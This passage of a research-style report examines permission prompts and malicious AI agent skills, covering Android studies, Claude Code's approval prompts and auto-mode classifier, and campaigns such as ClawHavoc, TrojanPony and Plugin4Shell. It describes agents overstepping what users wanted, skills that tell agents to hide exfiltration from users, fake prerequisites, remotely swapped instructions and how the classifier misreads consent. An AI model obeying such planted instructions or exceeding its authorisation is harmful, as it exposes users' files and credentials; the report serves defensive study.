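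A manifest could also help the agent choose between tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the 544 scenarios with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10". With the labels, Qwen3.5-397B turned to a powerful tool too early in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4%. But it often still used a powerful tool after trying all the ordinary ones. The share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%.

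Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error raised that share to 51.1%. The share was 39.5% with the instruction but no labels, so the labels helped. Someone other than the skill's author would have to supply them, because the author could describe a dangerous tool as harmless.

Another approach is to decide on access for each step once the task is known. *From Procedures to Permissions* uses skills to train a main agent to choose which tools and files to give its helper agents. Training raised the precision of one model's file permissions from 35.4% to 59.5%, and the model also completed more tasks, but about two-fifths of the file access it granted was still unnecessary by the benchmark's standard. The method also relies on the skill's procedure as a guide to what each step needs, and deep-work's procedure includes sending the report to Telegram.

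## Do users read and understand permissions?

Most users don't read permission lists, and those who do often misunderstand them, as researchers found for Android apps in 2011. Phones have since switched to showing a prompt when an app first needs access, which gives people a better idea of the reason for the request. Coding agents also request permission at the moment of use, but so often that users approve nearly everything, and their requests can be harder to interpret than a phone's.

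### Android's installation page

In 2011, Android showed users a final page listing an app's permissions before installation, and they could either accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people read and understood this page. They surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, recruited through ads inside apps. In a separate laboratory study, the researchers met 25 people in a coffee shop, supposedly to discuss how they chose apps, and watched them install a coupon app on their own phones.

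The two studies agreed closely. In the survey, 17.5% of people said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, four of the 24 people whose behavior the researchers could count (17%) looked at them. Ten knew the page listed permissions but ignored them, and the other ten had never noticed them. Three of those who ignored the list said they used to read it. They may have grown tired of permission warnings, since about nine in ten apps displayed one.

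The survey also showed each person three warnings from a set of 11 and asked what each warning allowed an app to do. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, only eight (3%) got them all right. That figure understates what people knew, because an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. Just over half of all answers included at least one right option. The camera question was also harder than intended because any app could already view and edit the user's photos, which the researchers discovered later.

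Some of the confusion came from the page's large headings. For example, the permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". Nearly as many people thought the permission let an app charge their credit card as knew that it let an app make calls.

People had particular trouble working out what an app couldn't do. In the laboratory study, the researchers asked the 25 participants whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, no better than guessing. Of the 21 whose apps lacked that permission, 11 thought the app could send messages, including one who had done some Android programming. Users can't tell what a list rules out unless they know what else could have appeared on it, and Android had 134 permissions. So although the manifest limited what an app could do, few users could have worked out those limits.

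In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions. In the laboratory study, where the researchers asked for details, only five of the 25 participants could describe such a decision. Two of those five understood few or none of the permissions of an app they used.

Felt and colleagues thought the permission list might still help indirectly, if the one in five people who noticed and understood permissions warned others in reviews. Nearly everyone in the laboratory study read reviews, and six had already learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Reviewers could also warn users about popular skills, but they would often have to inspect the package themselves, because about seven in eight skills have no tool list.

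### Access people didn't expect

The permission list at installation shows users what an app may do, but not when. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) had 36 people use modified phones as their main phones for a week. The phones recorded 27 million requests by apps for protected resources. Three-quarters came when the user had no sign that the app was running, often because the screen was off. In one case, Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location, while the user was playing Solitaire.

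At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app requested sensitive data. Participants first guessed what the app had requested. The researchers then told them the answer and asked how much they had expected the request and whether they would have prevented it.

| | App in view | App in the background |
| - | - | - |
| Participant guessed the request correctly | 44% | 29% |
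| Average expectation, from 1 (low) to 5 (high) | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Participant would have blocked the request | 29% | 43% |

Participants would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. They thought the data was unrelated to the app's purpose in about half of those 149 requests, and in about a third they considered it too private, whether or not the app needed it.

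Participants gave these opinions after the fact. Blocking a request in a survey has no consequences, whereas blocking a map app's access to the user's location makes the app much less useful. Wijesekera and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have been wrong about what an app needed.

Asking users to approve every request would have been impractical, because apps made 213 requests an hour per user for 12 sensitive permissions. But asking only once would often have recorded the wrong preference. When survey participants were asked twice about the same app and permission, their two answers agreed only 51% of the time. Agreement rose to 84% when the app was either visible both times or hidden both times.

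Skills have the same problem with remembered approvals, because a user may want report-upload to send a report for one request but not for the next.

### Asking at the moment of use

Starting with version 6.0, Android asked for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks as they used their own phones. The participants accepted 84% of requests. When asked why immediately afterward, many said they had considered whether the app, or a feature they wanted, needed the permission.

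*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and territories for 30 days. Participants refused 12.2% of the requests they expected and 26.9% of those they didn't. They were poor at predicting an app's permissions when they installed it, but by the time a prompt appeared, they expected the request 72% of the time, and some had changed their minds after using the app.

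The prompts therefore seem to help people judge a request by what they are doing when it appears, which the installation page couldn't do. But neither study had a comparison group that saw the old page, so the results don't show how much the prompts improved people's decisions.

Some developers explain why their app needs a permission before requesting it. Cao and colleagues found that people refused 7.1% of requests with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. The lower refusal rate is an improvement only if the explanations are true, and Cao and colleagues cite earlier research that found many that weren't. A skill's description could similarly make a request seem reasonable to a user who can't check it.

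The wording used to describe access also affects how people judge it. Right after granting permissions, participants in the six-week study were comfortable with 90% of their decisions. At the end of the study, Bonné and colleagues asked about specific data, such as whether an app should be able to see the user's pictures, instead of naming the "storage" permission. Participants were not at all comfortable with 29% of the access they had granted. The final questions also covered apps from before the study, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

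Phones can rely on prompts partly because they show few of them. Participants in the ten-country study each made about 21 permission decisions in 30 days. Android's designers originally put permissions on the installation page because they feared that frequent prompts would lead people to accept them without reading, which psychologists call *habituation*. Asking only on first use reduces that risk, but the old answer then applies even when circumstances have changed.

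### What a skill's description tells its reader

People also read a skill's SKILL.md file when deciding whether to use the skill. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) examined how well the files of 878 cybersecurity skills inform these readers. Software searched each file for words and headings that suggested four kinds of information.

| Information for the reader | Share of skills |
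| - | - |
| What the skill relies on, such as inputs and tools | 92.1% |
| What kind of result it produces | 63.0% |
| Where it does or doesn't apply | 51.4% |
| An example task, sample or expected result | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

These figures are approximate because a heading such as "Usage" counted as an example, and one such as "Scope" as a statement of limits, regardless of the text beneath it. Wen also didn't check the results by hand. Wen did look more closely at six skills for detecting suspicious network traffic, and they support the general finding. Only one gave a concrete example of its output. For most of the others, Wen had to read the code to find out which command to run, what format the input needed, or what the output would contain.

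The study measured what the files contain and didn't test whether readers understood them. It also has no separate category for credentials or for where data is sent. Report-upload's author could add an example and a note on which reports it accepts, and pass all four tests without mentioning the token.

Vague descriptions are a problem for browser extensions too. Wen cites TKPERM, which compared descriptions with sensitive access on Android, Chrome and the automation service IFTTT, and found vague descriptions on all three. Even a user who reads an extension's page carefully won't learn from it why the extension needs access to every website if the page doesn't explain this. Wen proposes testing whether examples help readers understand skills, but warns that a well-chosen example could also make a skill seem more capable than it is.

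### Approving commands from an agent

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These rates alone don't show that users are careless, because someone who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they may do so because a plan is unsatisfactory rather than dangerous.

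A better test is to show people a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after at least 50 prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, although testers who saw many prompts may have differed from the others.

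The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than developers whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces most prompts. But even if those developers were three times as vigilant, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. The reports include only sessions that went wrong, so they don't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

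Developers describe their own decisions as more careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants said they considered an action's risk, its scope and whether it fit the task, and were most reluctant to allow destructive actions or access to sensitive data. They said time pressure and trust in the agent affected how closely they checked. They were less sure how agents used data or what happened out of sight. These are self-reports, and the Android survey shows how far self-reports can differ from behavior.

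### What "run shell commands" leaves out

An Android permission has a fixed meaning, even if few people know it. Permission to read contacts, for example, doesn't allow an app to send text messages. But a skill with permission to run shell commands can do almost anything the user's account can do. A user who fully understands that permission will know that the risk is large, but will know little about what a particular skill will do.

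A prompt that displays the actual command sometimes helps. The examples below show how much it can leave open.

| Command | What the user can tell | What the user can't tell |
| - | - | - |
| `rm -r build` | The agent will delete a folder called "build" | Whether the folder contains the only copy of something |
| `git push` | The agent will send commits to a server | Which server, and who can see the result |
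| `python3 upload.py report.pdf` | The agent will run a program, apparently on a report | What else the program reads, which token it uses, and where it sends the report |

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives `python3 setup.py` as a real example of a command that looks routine but, if approved, can run any code in the script.

The Android comprehension scores don't apply directly to agents, because they measured how well ordinary phone owners knew a fixed set of permissions, whereas many users of coding agents can read a command. But even an expert who reads only the prompt can miss what a script run by the command does. The findings about attention apply better to agents, where habituation is probably a larger problem. Anthropic says its prompts require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, compared with about 21 a month in the ten-country phone study.

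The research on expectations probably also applies to agent plugins and skills. A user who asked for a summary has good reason to be surprised by an upload, just as the Solitaire player had good reason to be surprised by Spotify's scan. But the user can only be surprised if the permission prompt reveals the upload.

### When a model answers the prompt

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users or administrators had chosen another default. In this mode, a reviewing model called a *classifier* answers most prompts in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions.

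The classifier is less reliable when an agent oversteps while trying to help. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions that went beyond what its employees had wanted, and the classifier allowed 17% of them. In most of those cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backward for people who carefully check every action.

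Like a person, a model can have trouble judging a skill's scripts. As Anthropic first described it, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. If Claude writes and runs a script, the classifier can take the script's contents into account. But the script in report-upload came with the skill, so the classifier might receive little more than the command that starts it. One of the classifier's rules blocks sending data to a service the user never specified, which is hard to apply when the destination appears only inside the script. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, so it may now do better in some of these cases.

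When models choose and approve a skill, the user may never see its declaration. Suppose someone asks an agent to find and install a skill for making charts. The agent reads the descriptions, picks one and runs the installation command, and a classifier approves it. The user might learn about the skill only from the agent's summary. A long list of tools or a vague warning would not deter a user who never reads it. An author who wants more installations would therefore have a reason to write the description for models.

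Another difficulty arises when an agent delegates part of a task to a helper agent, or *subagent*. The subagent treats the main agent's instructions as the user's request, so a task the user never authorized can look authorized. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it. When a person still has to decide, Claude Code shows a background subagent's permission prompts in the main session, with the subagent's name.

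### Tested changes and proposals

One way to make prompts easier to understand is to ask people about consequences, such as spending money, rather than about tools. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's original requests. There were three groups:

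- The first group approved or rejected each action.
- The second had a model review each action.
- The third set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

The rules gave the weakest protection. People who set them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who judged each action, and 14.5 points less than those with a model reviewer. Yan's totals imply that people blocked about 40% with rules, 54% with a model reviewer and 60% when they judged each action. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

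Most participants used the rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved many of the unrequested actions when prompted. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The experiment doesn't explain why these people approved more than those who had set no rules, because the three designs differed in several ways.

In this study, people who judged every action did at least as well as the model, whereas Anthropic's testers did far worse than its classifier. One likely reason is that the session was shorter, and 18 prompts leave people little time to grow used to them. The actions were also everyday, such as deleting something or spending money, and so easier to judge than a shell command. A small number of clear prompts may therefore work much better than Anthropic's results suggest.

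But consequence labels would need a reliable source. In the experiment, the researchers assigned the categories themselves. In a separate test, a model labeled 100 unfamiliar tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. It agreed with people on the main kind of action for 90% of the tools, but on the complete set of actions for only 69%. Yan didn't test whether a dishonest developer could fool the model with a false description, and a skill's author could try the same thing.

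Another change is to have users confirm actions at points during a task instead of confirming everything at the end. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 48 participants preferred this design. There is less evidence about its safety, since the preference doesn't show that it helps people catch more mistakes.

Several other changes are still proposals. Felt and colleagues suggested that Android describe risks instead of resources, for example by replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". That wording would be easier to understand, but it would omit the more serious risk that an app could send the user's contacts to a stranger. Designers of a skill's permission prompt would face the same choice between a short warning and a complete one.

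Some researchers want software to learn which requests a user would approve. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) presents people with hypothetical requests to a personal assistant to find out what affects their permission decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. For example, a system that learned from the approvals of Anthropic's testers would infer that they were willing to run dangerous commands.

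Salerno and colleagues also propose that prompts show whether an action is reversible, and that users be able to reject an entire approach rather than a single command. With today's prompts, someone who refuses to run report-upload's script might next see a request to send the same report with curl.

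## How do harmful skills get installed, and what changes after approval?

Most harmful skills get installed because they look like something useful, such as a calculator, an integration with a well-known brand, or an improved copy of a popular skill. In one study of 98,380 skills, researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 600. A skill can also turn harmful after a user has approved it, sometimes without any change to its files, and its declared permissions can stay accurate throughout.

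### Browser extensions

In 2014, Alexandros Kapravelos and colleagues built Hulk, a system that looked for malicious browser extensions by running 48,332 of them. An extension that steals bank passwords may do nothing until the user visits a bank's website, so a plain test run would miss it. Pandey and colleagues write that Hulk triggered the events each extension was waiting for and showed it web pages that adapted to what it did. Kapravelos and colleagues classified 130 extensions as malicious and another 4,712 as suspicious.

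Permissions do little to distinguish harmful extensions from harmless ones. An ad blocker and an extension that copies what people type on web pages can list the same access in their manifests, and Chrome will enforce both manifests correctly.

Skills have the same problem. Pandey and colleagues scored each skill's exposure, meaning how far its capabilities reached, and separately judged whether it seemed malicious. Of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure, 1,306 appeared harmless. None of the 338 listings flagged as suspicious or malicious had low exposure. A skill with low exposure is therefore probably safe, but most skills with high exposure appear safe too.

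Extensions can also become harmful after years of safe use. In December 2024, an attacker tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a data security company, into giving away access to the company's Chrome Web Store account. The attacker then published a new version of Cyberhaven's extension, which browsers installed automatically. For about a day, it collected users' cookies and login sessions.

Cyberhaven's extension was designed to stop company data from leaking, so it needed broad access to web pages. An attacker who takes over an extension like this can do a lot with the permissions users have already accepted, so the harmful update doesn't have to trigger a new warning.

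### Confirming 157 malicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skillsmp and skills.rest, in January 2026. They used software to search the skills for 14 suspicious patterns, such as gathering access tokens or downloading and running a program, with GPT-5.2 helping to find manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.

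The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container containing fake keys and recorded its processes, file access and network connections. Two researchers reviewed the 762 cases that showed suspicious behavior and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools whose normal work looks suspicious, such as password managers and software for testing a network's defenses.

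The true number is higher. Each run lasted at most a minute, and Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They also rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates. About eight were attacks that the test had missed, which suggests roughly 80 among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93% of the 413 contained code or instructions that stayed dormant during the run. The study doesn't establish how many of those would have done harm, so its minimum is firm but the maximum remains very uncertain.

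A single actor produced 85 of the 157 confirmed harmful skills. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, and all shared 26 lines of text, including a reassurance that credentials "are never transmitted". Without this actor, about one skill in 1,400 would be confirmed harmful.

#### What the malicious skills did

One skill, a calculator, gave a remote attacker control of a shell. Another sent the attacker a hidden copy of every email the agent wrote and instructed the agent not to tell the user. A third was a nearly exact clone of a legitimate presentation skill, but its author had added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. The clone's SKILL.md was 487 lines long, so even someone who had read the original could easily have missed the added lines.

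A skill for the messaging service Slack blocked the agent's tool for asking the user questions, which helped the skill act without the user's knowledge. The restriction alone doesn't prove bad intent, because Anthropic suggests it for background skills that shouldn't interrupt anyone.

Only four of the 632 separate problems found in these 157 skills were requests for permissions beyond what the skill's function needed. This makes sense because a skill already has the agent's access and gains little by drawing attention to it. A reviewer who looked for suspiciously long permission lists would have caught very few of these skills.

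Comparing each skill's behavior with its public description would have caught more. In 115 of the 157 malicious skills (73%), the researchers found behavior that a reader couldn't have inferred from the description, most often a connection to an undisclosed server. The comparison would have missed the other 42. Liu and colleagues recommend it as the best way to find malicious skills, arguing that "benign developers have no reason to hide functionality". But developers also leave things out by accident. Wu and colleagues found a mismatch of some kind in at least 80% of skills, so a registry that treated every omission as a warning sign would have to investigate most of its listings.

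### Fake prerequisites

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. Of these, 607 (86%) relied on a fake prerequisite. The skill itself may look harmless, but its instructions require the user or the agent to first install a helper program that is malware.

An attacker who presents malware as required software doesn't have to hide a capability. SKILL.md openly mentions the download, and many honest skills also need other software. An author could fill in all of ClawHub's fields for required programs and still lie about what the program is. This resembles a phishing email that urges an employee to install a security update, except that it may deceive the agent instead of a person.

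These 703 skills came from 50 accounts, and two accounts published 569 of them. About a third of the skills targeted cryptocurrency. Guo and colleagues started with published reports of attacks and then searched for other skills by the same accounts, so prolific attackers were bound to dominate the collection. The collection is useful for learning how known campaigns work, but it doesn't show how common malicious skills are or what less visible attackers do.

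The best-known campaign is ClawHavoc, which the security company Koi named in February 2026. Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and classified 341 as malicious, 335 of which used fake prerequisites. Antiy, another security company, later documented a ClawHub campaign that Guo and colleagues put at 1,184 skills. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

Only 12 of the 703 skills mainly attacked the agent itself, for example by replacing its goals or overriding its other instructions. The low count may reflect what researchers have found so far as much as what attackers prefer, since an installed virus is easier to recognize than text written to manipulate an agent.

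### Why published rates differ a hundredfold

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to 17%. They come from different registries and months, and count different things.

| Source of the figure | What counted | Result |
| - | - | - |
| Liu and colleagues, final stage | Harmful behavior in a test run, confirmed by two people | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| Scan reported by Paubox | The scanning company's label "malicious" | Over 3,000 of nearly 900,000 (about 0.3%) |
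| Snyk, cited by Guo and colleagues | Confirmed malicious payloads on ClawHub | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues, first stage | A match with a suspicious pattern | 4,287 of 98,380 (4.4%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | A model's threat score of 0.5 or more | 338 of 6,309 (5.4%) |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Malicious payloads in ClawHub's first weeks | About 17% |

Several studies that judge skills from their text and code find likely malicious intent in about 5% of them. An earlier study of 31,132 skills also found a rate of about 5%. Pandey and colleagues find this agreement somewhat encouraging but call it weak evidence. Liu and colleagues could confirm fewer than 4% of the skills that their own first stage had flagged, which is a reason for caution.

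Some of the difference is a matter of definition. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat in Pandey and colleagues' sample were openly published as hacking tools. A company might reasonably ban these, but a user who installs one gets a tool that matches its description. *Technical Report* (2026) rates downloads from unknown domains as critical, the same level as password theft, although an unknown domain could belong to a small software firm as well as to a criminal.

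The 17% figure, which Unit 42 attributes to Bitdefender, covers only one registry, ClawHub, during a month in early 2026 when it was new and attackers were flooding it.

Vendors' totals also depend on how much they scan. Paubox reports that one scan, apparently the research behind Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*, found about 600 malicious skills in March 2026 and more than 3,000 in May. Over the same period, the number of skills scanned rose from 60,000 to nearly 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%.

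These rates cannot be converted into a user's chance of installing something harmful, because that depends on which skills people choose. Choosing popular skills offers limited protection. Pandey and colleagues found that the threat rate on ClawHub fell from 4.6% among the least downloaded skills in their sample to 2.0% among the most downloaded. On skillsmp, where they measured popularity by GitHub stars, they found no clear trend.

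### What an approval covers

A user who reads a skill carefully and approves it has approved the text and code as they were that day. The skill's behavior can change later in several ways:

| What happens | What changes on the user's computer | What the user could learn by rereading SKILL.md |
| - | - | - |
| The author, or someone using the author's account, publishes a new version | The skill's files, once the user or the agent fetches the update | Any change to the instructions |
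| A package that the skill depends on gets a new release | Software outside the skill's folder, the next time the agent installs it | Nothing |
| Someone rewrites a web page that the instructions refer to | Nothing, until the agent reads the page and acts on it | Only the page's address |
| The agent fetches different code from the version a marketplace reviewed | The plugin's files | Any change to the instructions, if the user still has the reviewed version to compare |

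A tool that tracks changes to a skill's folder, such as skil-lock, can detect a new version of the skill but not a new release of an outside package or a change to a web page.

#### Dependencies

Most programs rely on packages maintained by other people, called *dependencies*. A developer can *pin* a dependency by naming an exact version. Without a pin, the computer usually installs the newest compatible version.

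Of the 2,871 listings in Pandey and colleagues' sample that declared at least one dependency, 2,830 (99%) left at least one unpinned. This count would include a skill that pinned nine of its ten packages, but one unpinned package is enough for new code to arrive without anyone changing the skill.

Suppose the script in report-upload uses a package to read PDF files. The skill's author is honest and has corrected the header to cover the shell command and the upload. A year later, someone steals the package maintainer's password and publishes a version that copies every PDF it opens to another server. New users of report-upload would install that version along with the skill. The header would still be correct at its level of detail, because it already covered shell and network use.

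A pinned package doesn't receive security fixes until someone changes the pin. Pinning also doesn't help if the author picked the wrong package. Pandey and colleagues checked that the packages existed, but not that they were the ones the authors had meant, so a lookalike package would have passed.

In 75 listings, a dependency was on a host that a stranger might be able to take over. AIR, a company that sells security products for agent add-ons, says it found a similar weakness in the repositories where skills are stored. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports 925 skills already in use that were open to hijacking in this way, and puts the number of affected agents at 134,000. Both numbers are the company's own, and it uses the stronger word "hijacked" for the skills.

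SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* warns that skills from a plugin marketplace can influence which packages Claude Code installs. Such a skill could affect a developer's project and, through it, people who have never used an agent.

### Instructions on someone else's website

In June 2026, AIR showed that a skill's behavior can change after it passes review, even if nobody edits the skill. AIR published brand-landingpage, a skill that interviewed users about their brand and designed a web page for them. The skill was competently written and contained no malicious code.

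*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraces how the skill worked, using AIR's report and the records left on GitHub. The skill relied on a real Google design tool. Its instructions were to open a documentation page for that tool, treat the page as authoritative, and handle any installation without troubling the user. The page was on a lookalike site that AIR controlled, so AIR could change the page's instructions to agents after the skill had passed its checks.

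Hoppe points out that almost everything in the file is good practice. New software changes quickly, so an author has good reason to send the agent to the latest documentation, and few users want to hear about each installation step. Only the address was wrong, and a reader would have had to know Google's real address to notice.

AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram ad. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that every scanner it tried had marked the skill as safe. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the number. In September, AIR said the same test had "seized control of over 26,000 agents", but the test didn't demonstrate that much, because its harmless payload only collected the user's email address.

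The test doesn't depend on that number, though. A declaration that brand-landingpage reads web pages and installs software would have been true both before and after AIR changed the page. To describe the risk, the author would have had to declare that the skill follows instructions from a particular website, and a reader would have had to recognize that website as a fake.

When Hoppe wrote about the skill three months later, the file was still in a public GitHub repository and still linked to AIR's site. If AIR gave up that address, the next owner could control the install instructions that agents reach through the remaining copies.

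### Clones that turned harmful later

Attackers have used the same kind of delay. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. Zenity used the announcement to launch a service that tests skills by running them, so it had a commercial reason to stress that other methods miss attacks.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes the main campaign, in which attackers copied real skills and published them on skills.sh under names that users could mistake for the original ones. The copies were harmless while installs grew, but the attackers later added instructions for the agent to search for access keys, cloud credentials and database logins.

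One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity stresses that these are total downloads, not individual victims. They must also include downloads from before the attackers changed the skills, so the number of people who received a harmful version could be far smaller. The high count still helped the attackers by making the copies look trustworthy to the next user.

A user who read one of these copies while it was still harmless would have found nothing wrong. Rereading it after each update would have revealed the new instructions, but few people are likely to do that for every skill they use.

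AIR reported another campaign, TrojanPony, on 26 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing "improved" versions of popular coding skills since July. These included a genuine, digitally signed Windows program, which loaded the attacker's code from the same folder and installed data-stealing software. The program's signature was valid but didn't cover the attacker's file.

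AIR counted 487 public repositories that contained the malicious files. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies of other users' repositories, so the total is a better measure of how widely the files spread than of how many attacks there were. Another 20 were real developers' projects that the attacker had altered with a stolen access token. Like Cyberhaven's users, people who trusted those developers had chosen a reliable source, but someone else was publishing under its name.

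### Plugin4Shell

A marketplace can guard against changes made after review by pinning each plugin to the version it reviewed. Git gives each saved version, or *commit*, an identifier calculated from its contents, so different code produces a different identifier. The marketplace can record the reviewed commit's identifier and have agents install exactly that commit. Claude Code users have few other protections. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026) reports that the Claude Code plugin marketplace has no central vetting, no code signing and no sandbox while plugins run.

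On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested a plugin's pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, while the pin still appeared to be in force. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to do anything once the plugin is installed.

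This mainly affected users who had pinned their plugins, since those who hadn't were already exposed to any change an author made. It was also unrelated to declarations. A reviewer could have checked that a plugin's manifest matched its code and approved it, and users would still have received a different version.

AIR claims that millions of agents were vulnerable, but an attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin that people used. AIR acknowledges that marketplaces could block the main form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, whose naming rules prevent it. Gemini CLI would still be vulnerable to a second form. Many registries already consist largely of GitHub links, so the number of plugins an attacker could have swapped was probably much smaller than the number of agents with the flaw.

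According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), Claude Code fixed the problem in version 2.1.179 and Codex in version 0.146.0. Users of older versions have to update the agent itself, because the marketplace can't fix a missing check in the agent.

AIR also describes Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, but OpenClaw had fixed a closely related one in May. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53810* explains that each OpenClaw plugin package contained metadata that specified which code to load. OpenClaw didn't check that this was the code it had scanned before installation, so a malicious publisher could present harmless files for the scan and use the metadata to load others. The attack relied on the structured part of the package, where a user might hope to find a reliable declaration.

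### After a registry removes a skill

Liu and colleagues reported all 157 of their confirmed skills, and the registries eventually removed or delisted every one. By then, the skills had been available for up to three months.

Removing a listing doesn't delete the copies people have already installed. After Zenity's report, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* noted that the skills were gone from the registry but users had to remove installed copies themselves. Copies also remain elsewhere. The account that started TrojanPony no longer existed when AIR counted the 487 repositories, but one of the malicious skills was still listed on skills.sh as having passed three security audits.

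Deleting a malicious skill's folder may not stop the attack. Guo and colleagues describe a skill called project-init that added an automatic command to Claude Code's settings. Every new session then downloaded and ran the attacker's code, whether or not the user used the skill again. Anyone who finds a malicious skill therefore also has to check the agent's settings and replace any password or token the skill could have read.

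## Can registry review catch false declarations?

Registry review can catch many false declarations, because a registry has each skill's files and can compare them with the author's declarations. Reviewers who rely on the author's answers catch far fewer, as Amazon's certification of voice apps showed. Finding the few malicious skills in a registry is harder, since even a good detector will flag many more harmless skills than malicious ones.

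### What earlier store reviews achieved

#### Screening Chrome extensions for malware

Google built WebEval to find malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports a detection rate of 96.5%. Over three years, Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all extensions submitted. It removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation, and fewer than 100 escaped immediate detection.

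A detection rate like this can only include malicious extensions that someone eventually identified. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that "security-noteworthy" extensions had stayed in the store for years and affected almost 350 million users. That category includes extensions with security flaws as well as malicious ones, so the figure isn't a count of malware victims. But Google vets every new extension before publication, and *It's not Easy* (2025) points out that these extensions had all passed.

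WebEval's results are about malicious extensions, not unnecessary permissions. Around the same time, *A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* found that almost half of Chrome extensions requested permissions they didn't use. A store can therefore be good at removing malware and still leave most excess permissions in place.

#### Submitting voice apps that break the rules

In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested store review by submitting apps that should have failed. They sent 234 Alexa skills to Amazon and 381 voice assistant apps to Google between April 2019 and July 2020. Each app broke one of 55 rules, for example by carrying banned advertising or collecting children's names.

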